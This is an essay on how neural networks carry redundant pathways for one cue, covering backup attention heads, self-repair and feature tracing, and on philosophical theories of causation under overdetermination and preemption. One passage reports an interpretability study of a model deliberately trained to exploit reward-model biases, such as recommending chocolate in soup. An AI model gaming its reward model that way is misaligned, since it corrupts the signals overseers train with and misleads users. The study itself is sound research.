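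A last set of edits suggests that the cheese and the corner have partly separate pathways. Mini and colleagues measured the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese, then subtracted it while the agent chose its moves. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, often behaving as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference made by opening a path to the extreme top right drew the agent towards the corner. Combining the two edits produced both effects. But subtracting the corner difference did not make the agent any less likely to head for the corner, possibly because the corner also influences the action through pathways that this edit doesn't reach.

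### Heads that take over from other heads

The standard example of several pathways for one cue comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how the model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be Mary, the name that has occurred only once. The main steps are:

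1. Some heads detect that John has already occurred.
2. Other heads use this to direct attention away from John.
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The researchers measured performance by comparing logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next word. Mary's logit was 3.56 higher than John's on average, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

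Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This erases the information about which name is right but keeps whatever the head outputs on every sentence of that form. The gap between the two names shrank by only 5% because other heads were now copying the name. The researchers called the eight with the largest direct influence backup name movers.

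Only four of the backup heads behaved much like name movers before the knockout. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both. One mainly copied the first John, and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses and copied the second John. The knockout therefore changed what some of these heads did, as well as how much they mattered.

Throughout, the answer depended on which name had been repeated, so this is one cue with several pathways. An earlier step in the same circuit comes closer to using two cues. The heads that direct attention away from John pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. In ordinary sentences, both signals indicate John. When Wang and colleagues made the two signals conflict, both affected where the name movers attended, but position had more effect.

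Their full circuit has 26 heads, including the backups, and it still misses some pathways. They tested this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, which should have affected both equally if the circuit contained everything relevant. Removing random sets of heads gave similar results in both, but by searching deliberately they found sets for which the results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap between the names.

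Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, and think redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers examine a narrow part of a model's behavior. Rushing and Nanda (2024) support this in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, where they observe that the backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text even when nothing has been knocked out. So these heads act as backups on one type of sentence but may have a regular function on others.

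*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups more systematically, ranking components by how much more their removal matters once the main ones are gone. The method recovered the known backups in GPT-2 small and helped complete circuits in eight models from six other architecture families.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed circuits that handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, then repeated the search that had found them and found no strong, compact replacement. The search could have missed a backup spread over many connections. Searches can also overcount mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that searches on different inputs find circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function. Finding different circuits for different inputs therefore doesn't show that the network handles those inputs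 differently.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which trains a network to work with some units missing. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a language model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. So dropout isn't necessary for backups, though it may contribute to them in models that use it.

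They used 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared two measures of its importance to the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer adds to that answer's logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let all later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should usually be at least as large, because later layers also lose the information they were getting from the original output.

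The later layers compensated for much of the loss. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute far more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. At the same time, the model's late MLP layers, which process each word position separately, lowered the logit of the top answer less than they normally do.

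Together, the two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers, where they were strongest. Later attention layers contributed more of the compensation when the experimenters replaced earlier layers. When they replaced layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP layers that had stopped lowering the answer's logit.

McGrath and colleagues altered layers but not prompts, so their results concern several pathways for one cue. They did not test whether two different facts in a prompt could each have produced the answer.

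### Restored output without a second pathway

A restoration of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of a component's work has a backup. Suppose a component adds 1 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. At least three mechanisms could produce these numbers:

| What changes after the removal | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
| A backup that contributed 0 now contributes 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
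| A later part that subtracted 0.7 now subtracts nothing | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 |
| Normalisation scales up the 4 points that other parts contribute | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 × 1.175 = 4.7 |

In the first row, a second pathway supplies most of the answer. The second row, which follows an example from Rushing and Nanda, has no second pathway, so removing the component leaves nothing in favour of the answer. The loss is small only because the component's net contribution was already small. Researchers call this anti-erasure, because the later part was erasing some of the component's output and stops when the component is removed.

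The third row depends on a routine step in language models. Before producing its output, the model divides its activity by a number proportional to that activity's overall size, which keeps the scale stable. If a component pushes in the same direction as the rest of the network, removing it reduces the overall size. The model then divides by a smaller number, so everything that remains counts for more, even though nothing has taken over the missing component's job.

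Rushing and Nanda measured all three mechanisms. They removed single attention heads from models of several families by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They tested the models on ordinary text from their training data instead of on one task. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that isn't lost from the final logit when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

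Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes the model did better with a head removed, because changes elsewhere more than made up for the loss. This variation is a good reason not to apply an average such as 70% to any single decision.

Normalisation compensated for removed attention heads more than Rushing and Nanda had expected. A head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, is a clear case. The model runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, so no other component comes after this head and only normalisation can compensate for its removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that across many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they describe the same figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they advise reading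 it as a rough indication.

The effect also depends on how an experimenter removes a head. The researchers tested another last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of words where its direct effect was largest. Normalisation boosted the remaining activity on 91% of these words when the researchers replaced the head's output with output from other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they set its output to zero. Some of a network's apparent robustness can therefore come from the experimenter's choice of replacement.

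Anti-erasure was often concentrated in a few neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most helpful neuron in the final layer offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But different neurons helped on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of words.

Genuine backup and anti-erasure can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, one by one from the larger Pythia-410M. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied words suppressed them less. By the tenth removal, this suppression had almost vanished. Measuring only the final output would have shown just the sum of these two responses.

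### Why would a network repair itself?

A trained network's ability to compensate for a missing attention head looks wasteful, because the network never loses one in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break a component, in which case robustness would help during training even if it never helped afterwards.

Rushing and Nanda favour iterative inference, the idea that each layer receives a rough answer and acts to reduce the remaining error. Suppose an early layer writes a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to do the job copies the name and also cancels the signal, so later heads do nothing. If an experimenter removes the first head, the signal survives and a later head responds to it. In an experiment that fits this idea well, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the input that the name movers normally receive,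 and the backups began to move names. On this account, the backups are ordinary heads that are usually inactive because an earlier head has already done the job.

There is also evidence against the idea. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that some basic types of head do not seem to get repaired. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found that the backup heads in Pythia-410M did not step in when the experimenters cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backups. So the change that triggers those backups must reach them at least partly through other components.

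Self-repair could also be a side effect of something models do all the time. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven language model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing has been removed from the model. The similarity in direction between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, on a scale where 1 is full agreement, 0 is no relation and −1 is exact reversal.

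The reversal adapts to the previous layer. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote something in the direction of what was missing, especially early in the network. A layer that continually adjusts its predecessor's output could therefore appear to repair damage, although they caution that this compensation may have a separate cause. The reversal can't explain the backup name movers, because GPT-2 is one of the two model families in which Patrawala and colleagues did not find it.

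The way researchers look for self-repair may also bias what they find. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that earlier studies found compensating components by removing something and looking for what changed. The usual way of measuring a component's direct effect becomes less accurate further from the output, and the paper argues that this is why every known compensator lies in a late layer. Backups could also exist undetected in early layers.

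### Pathways that run side by side

Self-repair becomes visible only when someone removes part of a network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for parallel pathways in an intact model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable substitute for the model from units called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt, then checked the traces by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

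Almost every prompt investigated had several pathways contributing to the answer. Some of these pathways duplicate each other and others complement each other. The answer would stay the same without one pathway only if another duplicates it.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. One pathway in the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with the request for a capital to reach Austin. Another goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Both start from the same cue and promote the same answer, so they are at least partial duplicates. The direct pathway seems to be weaker, because when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. But the two pathways promoted different answers after this swap, so the result doesn't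 show whether the direct pathway could produce Austin alone.

Addition gives a clear example of complementary pathways. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 and another computes that it ends in 5. Together they give 95, which neither pathway could determine alone. The same last-digit features also help the model predict dates in academic citations. In a citation where the model was about to write 1995, the researchers replaced the features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with those for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9". The prediction changed to 1998, leaving the decade unchanged.

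In a question about Michael Jordan's sport, features for his name favour basketball, while the word "sport" favours sports in general. The two cues are mostly complementary, since "sport" can't single out basketball. The name might be enough by itself, in which case only the word "sport" would be redundant.

The closest case to a redundantly encoded goal is a version of the model deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. The model answered "chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient for a soup.

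Lindsey and colleagues found two kinds of pathway behind this answer. One ran through features for reward-model biases, which were active in every conversation between a person and the assistant. The other ran directly from features for cooking, such as herbs, to "chocolate". The first looks like a general aim of pleasing reward models, and the second like a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food comes up. They start from partly different cues, the conversation format and the recipe, but both make "chocolate" more likely.

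The habit contributed much more to the answer than the general aim did. But when the researchers pushed the bias features below zero, the answer changed to "vegetables", so the weaker pathway could still decide the outcome. Pushing a feature below zero is closer to contrary substitution than to blanking, because it can push the model away from "chocolate" rather than only remove support for it. So the habit might still have produced "chocolate" if the bias features had been absent.

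## What do theories of causation say when either cue would have sufficed?

Suppose the chocolate habit and the general aim of pleasing reward models would each have produced the answer "chocolate" on its own. Which of them caused it? The OR policy raises the same question in its simplest form at (1,1), where either cue would have been enough. We assume that both pathways run all the way to the output. Under some theories of causation, each cue caused the output, under others neither did, and under one the cause is the two cues together.

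### Counterfactual dependence

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* describes Lewis's 1973 theory, in which one event causes another if a chain of events links them and each event in the chain counterfactually depends on the one before. Suppose both cues are 1, one internal unit of the OR policy copies X, another copies Y, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The first unit depends on X, but the output doesn't depend on the first unit, because the second is still 1. The chain from X to the output is therefore broken, and so is the chain from Y, so neither cue is a cause under this theory.

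The output depends on at least one cue being 1, so a purely counterfactual theory could name the disjunction "X = 1 or Y = 1" as the cause. Halpern and Pearl don't allow disjunctive causes. They argue that once we know all the facts, "A or B caused it" can only mean that A caused it or that B did, though they admit they have no strong intuition about this.

### Conditions that are enough for the effect

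Other theories start from sufficiency. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) considers a short circuit that sets a house on fire. The short circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient, since the fire needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. But the short circuit and these other conditions were sufficient together, and the others would not have been sufficient without it. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

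Under the OR policy, each cue is sufficient without any help, so it isn't strictly an INUS condition. Mackie covers such cases with the phrase "at least an INUS condition". But on his account, "A caused P" usually makes four claims:

1. A is at least an INUS condition of P.
2. A was present.
3. Any other factors that A needed were present.
4. Every sufficient condition that doesn't include A was absent.

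At (1,1), each cue satisfies the first three claims but fails the fourth, because the other cue is also present and sufficient. Mackie's example is a man shot by a firing squad, with two bullets passing through his heart at once. Neither bullet satisfies the analysis, and only the disjunction of the two was necessary on that occasion. Mackie thought this result matched our hesitation to say that either bullet caused the death, and left us free to add a rule that counts each bullet as a cause.

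Mackie also made causes relative to a field, the range of cases within which a cause has to make the difference. A dose of radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, but not why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. If the field contains only the states a policy was trained on, X = 1 and Y = 1 are each necessary and sufficient for output 1 under every policy in the four-policy table, including the one that ignores Y. Mackie's analysis can separate the four policies only if the field includes the conflicting states, which never occurred in training.

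The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test in 1985. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that a cause, in this sense, belongs to a set that suffices for the outcome but wouldn't suffice without it. The set containing only X = 1 is sufficient for output 1, and the empty set left after removing X = 1 isn't, so X passes the test. Y passes for the same reason. The set containing both cues would still be sufficient without X, but the test needs only one set in which X is necessary. Unlike Mackie's fourth claim, it doesn't require other sufficient conditions to be absent.

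### Writing the policy as equations

Most recent definitions of causation use structural equations. A causal model gives an equation for each variable it is meant to explain. These variables are called endogenous, and factors outside the model fix the rest, which are called exogenous. Each equation works like an assignment in a computer program, with the variables on the right determining the one on the left. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value and recompute everything that depends on it.

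We can write the OR policy and its training situation as

S = U, X = S, Y = S, output = max(X, Y).

S is whatever makes the cues agree, such as the correct direction at the fork with two signs, and U stands for the outside factors that determine S. If U is 1, every variable is 1. Setting one cue, X, to 0 leaves the other cue, Y, at 1, so the output stays at 1. Setting S to 0 changes both cues to 0, so the output also becomes 0.

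The output therefore depends on the common source even though it depends on neither cue. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a model with this structure to argue against an earlier definition by Christopher Hitchcock. That definition examines one causal path at a time while holding the others at their actual values, so it misses the influence of S. But knowing that S is a cause doesn't tell us which cue the policy tracks, since the output depends on S under all four policies. We therefore leave S out from here on and let outside factors set X and Y separately.

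### What the Halpern-Pearl definitions allow us to change

Halpern and Pearl's idea is that a cause may make a difference only under some contingency, meaning a hypothetical change to other parts of the situation. Their 2005 definition sets limits on these changes. X = 1 is a cause of output 1 if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X and the output both actually had the value 1.
- **AC2.** We can divide the variables into two groups, one containing X and the output and the other containing variables that we may set to test values, so that (a) with the test values in place, some other value of X makes the output differ from 1; and (b) with X at 1, the output stays at 1, even if we apply only some of the test values and even if we reset any variables in X's group to their actual values.
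- **AC3.** The cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing could count as the cause of a forest fire.

To test X under the OR policy, we give Y the test value 0. Changing X to 0 then makes the output 0, which satisfies (a). Keeping X at 1 keeps the output at 1 whether or not we set Y to 0, which satisfies (b). X is a single variable, so AC3 holds too. The same argument works for Y, so each cue is a cause.

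Condition (b) includes the words "only some of the test values" because of a counterexample to Halpern and Pearl's first definition, from 2001. In the counterexample, one person loads a gun that a second person never fires, while a third shoots the prisoner. Suppose a policy has the same structure and outputs 1 if Y is 1, or if X and a confirming cue C are both 1. In the actual case, X and Y are 1 and C is 0. If we set C to 1 and Y to 0, the output depends on X, so the 2001 definition counted X as a cause. But if we set only Y to 0 and leave C at 0, the output is 0 even though X is 1, so the 2005 definition excludes X.

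In 2015, Halpern replaced AC2 with a simpler condition, because he thinks causation should depend on what actually happened. We may still change the candidate cause, but we can hold other variables only at their actual values. Under the OR policy, holding Y at 1 keeps the output at 1 whatever the value of X, so X is not a cause. By the same reasoning, neither is Y. Changing both cues makes the output 0, and both changes are needed, so the pair is the cause. Halpern calls each cue "part of a cause", and suggests that people often mean this when they call something a cause.

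Under the 2005 definition, each cue is a cause at (1,1) for both OR and AND. The 2015 definition distinguishes the two cases because under AND the output already depends on each cue separately. Halpern thinks that calling each cue a full cause is arguably an advantage of the older definition, and that distinguishing OR from AND is arguably an advantage of the newer one.

We can't always treat "part of a cause" in the newer definition as equivalent to "cause" in the older one. Halpern proved that every part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under the 2005 one, but the reverse can fail. Take the signpost policy, which goes where sign X points and follows sign Y only if X is blank, and suppose that both signs read "left":

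- If each sign can read "left", "right" or be blank, changing X to "right" changes the action. X is a cause by itself under the 2015 definition. Y isn't even part of a cause, since it would be superfluous in the pair.
- If each sign can only read "left" or be blank, changing X alone no longer matters. The pair is now the cause, and Y is part of it.

The policy behaves the same way in every state that both models allow. The models differ only in the values X could have had. Under the 2005 definition, Y is a cause in both models, because the policy follows Y when X is blank. The choice between blanking and contrary substitution can therefore affect what counts as a cause, as well as what an experiment finds.

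Something similar happens with a policy that adds up its cues and acts above a threshold. In an example from Halpern, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are causes, as under AND. If it takes 50, the case resembles OR. If it takes 80, only the first company is a cause under the 2015 definition. Under the 2005 definition, the second is also a cause if the first could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if it could only have dumped 0 or 100. Under that definition, whether a policy's weak cue counts as a cause would depend on whether the strong cue could have been partly visible.

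*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) offers a general definition that takes the set of permitted contingencies as a parameter. This identifies where the theories disagree, but someone still has to choose the set. Halpern and Hitchcock have suggested considering only hypothetical situations at least as normal as the actual one. If "normal" means "occurred in training", the only normal alternative to (1,1) is (0,0), which requires changing both cues. The 2015 definition then makes the pair the cause under all four policies, so we can't tell the policies apart unless we also consider states where the cues conflict, even though those states never occurred in training.

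Later revisions have generally not followed Halpern in demoting the individual cues. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), the philosopher Sander Beckers put the NESS test into structural equations and added a difference-making condition, roughly that the opposite value of the candidate cause would not have produced the same effect. Setting X to 0 could not have produced output 1, so X still counts as a cause, and so does Y. Beckers's more recent definition, in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), requires counterfactual dependence in some simplified version of the true model, and differs from the previous one only in rare cases. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) places a 2021 account by Dmitri Gallow in the broader family of theories based on dependence under some contingency.

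### A degree of responsibility for each cue

In the definitions so far, something either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility. A cause's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, each voter's degree is 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before that voter's vote could decide the result. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's degree is 1.

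At (1,1), the OR policy's output would depend on X only if we changed Y, so k is 1 and each cue scores 1/2. Under AND, the output already depends on each cue, so k is 0 and each cue scores 1. The scores add up to 1 under OR and 2 under AND, so unlike Shapley values, they aren't shares of a fixed total.

The table compares these results with those for the majority policy, which outputs the value that at least two of its three cues have.

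| Definition | OR at (1,1) | AND at (1,1) | Majority at (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual dependence | neither cue | each cue | no cue |
| Mackie's four claims | neither cue | each cue | no cue |
| NESS | each cue | each cue | each cue |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | each cue | each cue | each cue |
| Halpern, 2015 | the pair | each cue | each of the three pairs |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each | 1/2 each |

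Under a majority rule, any two cues are enough to produce the output but no single cue is, so each pair is a cause under the 2015 definition. The degree of responsibility does not distinguish OR from majority, because it measures how close the output is to depending on a cue, not whether that cue could have produced the output alone.

Chockler and Halpern also use the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If a system meets its specification in three states and one would have been enough, each state scores 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of any two. An engineer might therefore welcome low scores, but they also mean that changing a single cue will reveal little about which cue a policy tracks.

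If we are unsure how the world works, we can average the degree of responsibility over the possibilities. Chockler and Halpern call this average the degree of blame. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. They define blame by what an agent believed before acting, but a researcher who is unsure about a policy can do the same calculation. If the four policies in the table of policies that fit the training are equally likely, X's responsibility at (1,1) is 1 under the X policy, 0 under the Y policy, 1 under AND and 1/2 under OR. The average is 5/8, and Y's is the same.

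### How the network computes OR

These verdicts can change when we add the network's internal units to the causal model. Suppose a network computes OR with three units. The first is active only for X without Y, the second only for Y without X, and the third only for both together. The output is 1 if any unit is active. At (1,1), only the third unit is active.

Under the 2015 definition, we can now hold the "Y without X" unit at its actual value of 0. Changing X to 0 then switches off the "both" unit and leaves no other unit on, so the output falls to 0. X is now a full cause, and so is Y by the same argument. Halpern, who describes this model with a lightning strike and a dropped match, considers the change reasonable. Including the mechanism suggests that we care how the output came about, and without X it would have come about differently.

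Suppose another network adds the cues and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1. Holding the total at 2 keeps the output at 1, so even with the total included in the model, the pair is still the cause and each cue is only part of it. The two networks give the same output in all four states, but the 2015 definition treats them differently.

The total causes more trouble for the H-account, a definition that Halpern attributes to the philosopher Ned Hall. Under this definition, we can change Y to reveal X's influence only if the change leaves every variable on the path from X to the output at its actual value. Each cue counts as a cause in the bare OR model, but neither does once we include the total, because changing the other cue lowers the total from 2 to 1. Halpern objects that this condition is too strict, and that the change should only have to leave the output as it was.

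If the causal model includes only the "Y without X" unit, and X acts on the output directly, X is the sole cause under both the 2005 and 2015 definitions. Both definitions handle preemption this way.

Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims are relative to a model. They see this as an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model better represents the situation. We can check a proposed model of a trained network against its units and weights. But the same network can be described as neurons, attention heads or features, and these descriptions may have different intermediate variables. A verdict under the 2015 definition therefore needs a stated list of variables and a reason for choosing it.

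### One cause or two?

In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) distinguishes individualism, the view that each overdetermining event is a cause, from collectivism, the view that only the events together are a cause. He gives four arguments for individualism, using the example of two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same time.

Schaffer argues that each throw plays the roles we expect of a cause. Knowing about one throw is enough to predict that the window will break, and citing it explains the breakage. Throwing that rock harder would have changed how the window broke, and a court would hold each vandal responsible. The philosopher Hugh Mellor objected that neither throw raises the probability of the breakage, since the other already makes it certain. Schaffer replies that preempting causes can fail this test too. If a weak thrower acts first and so stops a strong one from throwing,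 the window becomes less likely to break, but the weak thrower's rock may still break it.

This argument is weaker for a policy's cues. Because the cues always agreed in training, X predicts the output even under the policy that ignores X. Small changes to X may also leave a discrete action unchanged, though they can still change the score that determines it, as blanking the weaker cue did in the two-weight model.

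Schaffer's argument from complete processes transfers better. An unbroken series of events leads from each throw to the broken window, and such a process is nearly sufficient for causation. A collectivist could answer that counterfactual dependence is nearly necessary. Schaffer gives processes more weight in redundant cases because preemption shows that an effect need not depend on its cause when a backup is present. In a network, the corresponding evidence would be two pathways, each carrying one cue's influence to the output.

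Schaffer also asks collectivists where the pair gets its power. If a single rock causes nothing, it is mysterious how two together can break a window. If each rock causes part of the breakage, it is hard to see why it isn't a cause of the whole, since its part would have been enough. This argument fits the two-weight model well, because each cue adds to the output and either contribution would produce the action. It doesn't settle whether each cue is a cause in the majority policy, where no single cue would be enough.

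The last argument is about how descriptions affect the way people count causes. People tend to count nine causes when a group is described as nine riflemen, but only one when the same group is described as a firing squad. Schaffer thinks the second description merely directs attention to the group, and that collectivists have no similar explanation of why the first makes people count individuals. Researchers face the same choice of description when they group several CoinRun cues as "the end of the level".

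Louis Loeb argued for individualism in some cases and collectivism in others. Suppose someone sees the dog outside through the window and, at the same moment, reasons that it must be there. Loeb thought that this person has still inferred where the dog is, so the reasoning must individually cause the belief. But when two assassins shoot at once, Loeb found it unclear that either one killed the victim, and took this to favour collectivism about killing. Schaffer answers that an unclear case doesn't count against individualism. The dog example is closer to a policy with two cues, and it supports saying that the policy uses both.

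Other critics doubt that overdetermination happens at all, or often enough to matter. Martin Bunzl argued that each rock affects exactly how the window breaks, so both are necessary for that particular breakage. Schaffer replies that by that standard, a dog barking in the distance would help cause a murder, because its sound makes a tiny difference to how the murder happens. With policies, we can choose the standard explicitly. In the two-weight model, either cue alone is enough for the action, but the exact score of 1 requires both.

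Sara Bernstein's *Essays on Overdetermination* criticises a common definition of overdetermination that requires each cause to be sufficient for the effect "in the way that it occurs". It argues that this definition has led philosophers to conflate several questions, including what overdetermination is and how often it happens. The definition gives different answers for the action and the score in the two-weight model.

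Jaegwon Kim objected that overdetermination would require a conspiracy or an improbable coincidence. Schaffer points out that the two halves of a large rock can each be enough to break a window, and that physical forces hold the halves together, so it is no coincidence that they strike together. Kim's objection hardly applies to trained policies, because the training environment makes the cues occur together, as in CoinRun.

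Some accounts also avoid choosing between individualism and collectivism. Swanson's *Indeterminacy in Causation* argues that it is sometimes indeterminate whether one thing caused another, and applies this to symmetric overdetermination. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* argues that the debate conflates two concepts. If we separate them, we can say that X and Y each contribute to the OR policy's output at (1,1) but neither makes a difference to it.

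## Can a working pathway be told apart from a backup?

So far we have assumed that both pathways run all the way to the output. If instead one pathway produces the action and the other is only a backup, most people would say that the policy acted on the first cue and not on the second. It is hard to tell which pathway is the backup, because the action may be the same in either case.

### Early preemption, late preemption and trumping

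Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, illustrate preemption with diagrams of neurons that either fire or stay idle. In early preemption, neuron c makes d fire, and d makes e fire. Neuron a would have made e fire through neuron b, but c inhibits b, so the chain from a stops before it reaches e.

Lewis's 1973 theory handles this case. E's firing does not depend on c, because without c to inhibit it, b would have made e fire. But e does depend on d, because if d alone had failed, c would still have inhibited b. Since d in turn depends on c, a chain of dependence leads from c to e.

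In late preemption, both causal chains are under way and one finishes first. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives just before Billy's, which flies through the space where the bottle used to be. The shattering doesn't depend on any stage of the flight of Suzy's rock, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so the chain of dependence that Lewis's account requires is missing.

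One repair is to ask when the bottle shatters as well as whether it does, since without Suzy's throw it would have shattered slightly later. L. A. Paul proposed such a theory, and *Causation As Influence* (Lewis, 2000) extended it to how the effect happens. Billy's rock also makes a minute difference, through its gravitational pull on Suzy's, so Lewis compares how much difference each throw makes. Collins and colleagues describe a case in which this repair fails. Suppose that one neuron's signal produces the effect and also slows a rival signal. Without the first signal, the rival would have arrived exactly when the first one did, so nothing about the effect depends on the signal that produced it.

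Late preemption is rare in the networks discussed here. A network that computes one action in a single pass produces it at a fixed stage, so neither pathway can trigger the action before the other. Late preemption would require a policy that works over several steps, for example one that acts as soon as the evidence from either cue passes a threshold.

Schaffer introduced a third kind, trumping, in *Trumping Preemption* (2000). In an example that Lewis discusses, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers hear both. If the orders conflicted, the soldiers would have to obey the major. Lewis concludes that they advance because of the major's order, even though nothing need have stopped the sergeant's order from reaching them.

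Trumping led Lewis to abandon the idea that whether a chain of events is causal depends only on the chain itself and the laws of nature. If that idea were right, we could run a policy with Y blanked, when the action clearly depends on X, and record the activity on X's pathway. If the same activity occurred with both cues present, X's pathway would be causal then too. But the sergeant's order sets off much the same chain of events whether or not the major speaks, so by the same reasoning the sergeant would count as a cause even when the major's order trumps his. The comparison can therefore show that a pathway ran, but not that the output used what the pathway delivered.

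### A policy with a fallback

The signpost policy resembles the soldiers. It goes where sign X points, and follows sign Y only if X is blank. If we write left as −1, right as 1 and blank as 0, its output is

X + (1 − |X|)Y.

The second term is zero whenever X points somewhere. We saw earlier that blanking can't distinguish the two signs, but contrary substitution shows that X has priority. Similarly, the soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!" but not if the sergeant had. But priority is compatible with both early preemption and trumping.

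Bernstein, in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, argues that trumping isn't a separate category, and that how we should classify such cases depends on when the mechanism settles which cause will count. Suppose a safe responds at midnight to the first command it received that day. One remote control sends a lock command at 6 a.m., and another sends the same command at noon. If the earlier command disables the route through which the later one could have worked, the case is early preemption. If the safe stores both commands and checks at midnight which came first, both processes are complete, and Bernstein classifies the case as a kind of overdetermination. Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, also finds little reason to count trumping as preemption.

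We can build the signpost policy either way. In an early-deciding version, an internal unit computes (1 − |X|)Y and the output adds X to it. When both signs read "left", the unit is 0, so Y's direction doesn't reach the output. If we hold the unit at 0, as Halpern's 2015 definition allows, and blank X, the output is 0 and the policy stands still. Blanking X is therefore enough to show that X is a cause.

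A version of the policy that decides late copies both signs forward and chooses between them at the output. If we blank X while the copy of Y still reads "left", the policy goes left anyway. So if blanking is the only change allowed, the pair of signs is still the cause, as it was without internal units. Under the 2015 definition, as for Bernstein, it therefore matters whether Y's signal stops before the last step.

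### Three networks that compute the same maximum

The signpost policy's behaviour at least shows which cue has priority. The OR policy outputs max(X, Y), which is symmetric in the two cues, so its behaviour can't show any priority. A network that computes this maximum may still process the two cues differently inside.

ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero. For all real numbers X and Y,

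max(X, Y) = X + ReLU(Y − X)

max(X, Y) = Y + ReLU(X − Y)

max(X, Y) = (X + Y + |X − Y|)/2.

In the top formula, if Y is larger than X, the ReLU term adds the difference, bringing the total to Y. Otherwise it adds nothing. The middle formula swaps the roles of the cues. The bottom one takes the average and adds half the absolute difference. Since |X − Y| equals ReLU(X − Y) + ReLU(Y − X), we can build all three from ReLU units and direct connections. We call them the X-first, Y-first and averaging networks.

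These networks give the same output for every pair of inputs, so no experiment that only changes the cues and records the output can tell them apart.

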